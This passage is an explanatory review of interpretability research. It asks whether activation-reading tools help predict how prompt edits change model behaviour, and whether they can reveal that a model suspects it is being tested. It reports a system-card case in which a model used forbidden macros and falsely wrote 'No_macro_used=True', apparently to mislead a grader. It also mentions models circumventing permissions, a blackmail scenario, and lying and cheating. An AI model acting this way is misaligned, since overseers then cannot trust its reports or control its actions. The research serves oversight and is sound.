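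These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, including repeats with two other predictors:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and the two autoencoders made Gemini clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues also varied how many calls Opus 4.8 could make and how many tokens each call covered, but the change in AUROC always stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Having Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better prompts and settings didn't help either. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims,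 before the researchers removed the vague or unreliable ones.

Three of the four researchers, Ong, Kantamneni and Marks, had also worked on the natural-language autoencoder, so bias against that tool is unlikely to explain the result.

### Why the tools added so little

When given the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor, Opus 4.8, changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

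In the `randomNum` case, the autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. In another case, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. Changing the default stopped the behaviour.

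But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. The predictor treated the default setting as irrelevant and lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32. The first estimate, based on the conversation alone, was closer to the truth.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. They stated the causal link for only three of 479 claims (0.6%) where the edit did change the behaviour. Applying the tool to every token, instead of only those the predictor chose, raised the rate to 1.2%.

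Vaguer clues were more common. They appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they contained some information. But adding them to a prediction based on the conversation raised its AUROC by only 0.001, which suggests the conversation already contained nearly all of that information.

Either the activations don't contain the causal link or the tools fail to describe it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides some evidence for the first explanation. The researchers gave 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B. A black square marked the correct answer to each of the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square from it to see whether the answer changed. A judge then had to work out from the autoencoder's description whether the square had influenced Qwen.

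Bazzani and Mossing improved the autoencoder by giving it activations from more layers and from earlier tokens, and by penalising false claims. Scores rose on most of their tests but not on this one, where they also stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. This is plausible, since the activations come only from the run with the original prompt.

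The tool did better when the answer concerned the text itself. Qwen identified essay writers' native languages more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the essays. However, Opus 4.8 read only the essays and did much better than Qwen did with either source. For someone investigating a small model, a stronger model that reads the same text may be more useful than a tool for examining the small model's internals.

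### What the comparison leaves out

The predictor could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering because these would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to predict. The comparison is therefore not evidence against methods that change activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a method to check the couplet. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, made matching changes throughout, and converted both versions back into activations. When they steered Opus 4.6 by the difference, it stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". They reported a success rate of only about 50%, and some lines were garbled. Still, this is much better evidence than the description alone that the model had planned the rhyme.

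Another limit is that nobody needs to predict the result of an edit they can run. The researchers chose this task because its answers are known, and they use it as a stand-in for harder questions without known answers. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Karvonen and colleagues think more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might be easier to recognise in activations. Even so, they find it discouraging that the tools didn't help with simple causes that anyone can check.

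### Did the model suspect a test?

It is hard to tell whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test if it didn't mention the suspicion. To remove the suspicion, researchers would have to make the prompt more realistic, which also changes its wording and perhaps its difficulty. If the behaviour then changes, any of these could be the reason. Telling the model that it isn't being tested might make it more suspicious.

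Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 ordinary Claude Code sessions, and both sessions were about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

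They then steered the model towards or away from a sense of being tested, and the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell as expected. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged. The actual percentages are harder to interpret, because if the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. The method can also miss suspicion. In a blackmail scenario, the model openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the method flagged, apparently because a random sample of tokens often misses a short remark.

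Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, agree that something in the activations differs between tests and ordinary use. They argue that it needn't be a belief about being tested, because a state that only tracks artificial wording or exam-style formatting would respond to the same changes.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't settle this, they add, because a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) cites an example. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar tool, found that its descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

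Even a real suspicion might not affect behaviour, just as Mythos 5 acknowledged the real internet more often in Anthropic's replays without acting differently. To test whether it does, researchers could steer against the suspicion and measure the change in behaviour, using random directions of the same strength for comparison. This test wouldn't be conclusive either, because the steering might also change something else.

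### How a system card uses these tools

In its system card for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retell an example from the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and put `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script.

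The autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader and presented that line as a way to mislead it, though the model's written output didn't mention a grader. Anyone who reads the script can see that the line is false, and might suspect deception without looking at the activations. The autoencoder added the more specific idea that the model was representing a grader internally.

Karvonen and colleagues say that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's findings with what the transcript already suggests. Readers therefore can't tell how much the tool contributed. A reading from after the model has acted may show that the model represents its action as deceptive, but not that it intended to deceive beforehand.

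Some claims about what a model believed also imply a prediction about how it would behave in a different situation. One system card stated that a model viewed getting around its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed doing so as illegitimate. In the CHIVE comparison, the tools did not help with predictions of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence and testing them with interventions where possible. For the macro example, researchers could tell the model that a person will read every line of the script, then count how often the false statement still appears.

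### Training a model to answer questions about itself

With access to a model, researchers can train it as well as read its activations. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models on CHIVE's results to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. On new cases, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had no such training and only read the conversations.

To test whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. In the reverse experiment, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. The models had apparently learned from the examples rather than from any special access to their own workings.

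*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reached a different conclusion. In this method, Qwen3.6-27B learns to play an extra role, called the observer, which answers questions about what the model did as an assistant. Part of the training uses prompt edits like CHIVE's. The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour, including flattery, lying and cheating on programming tasks:

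| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Training the assistant to be honest, then asking it | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |

The observer's largest gains were on questions that depend on comparing prompts, such as whether a user's opinion had changed the model's verdict. These are similar to the causal questions that the activation-reading tools couldn't help answer.

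Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps. But both did much worse than the model that read transcripts without this training, so the training may have suited them badly. The observer led when the methods had to answer immediately, but when they could reason first, the observer did about as well as another model reading the transcript.
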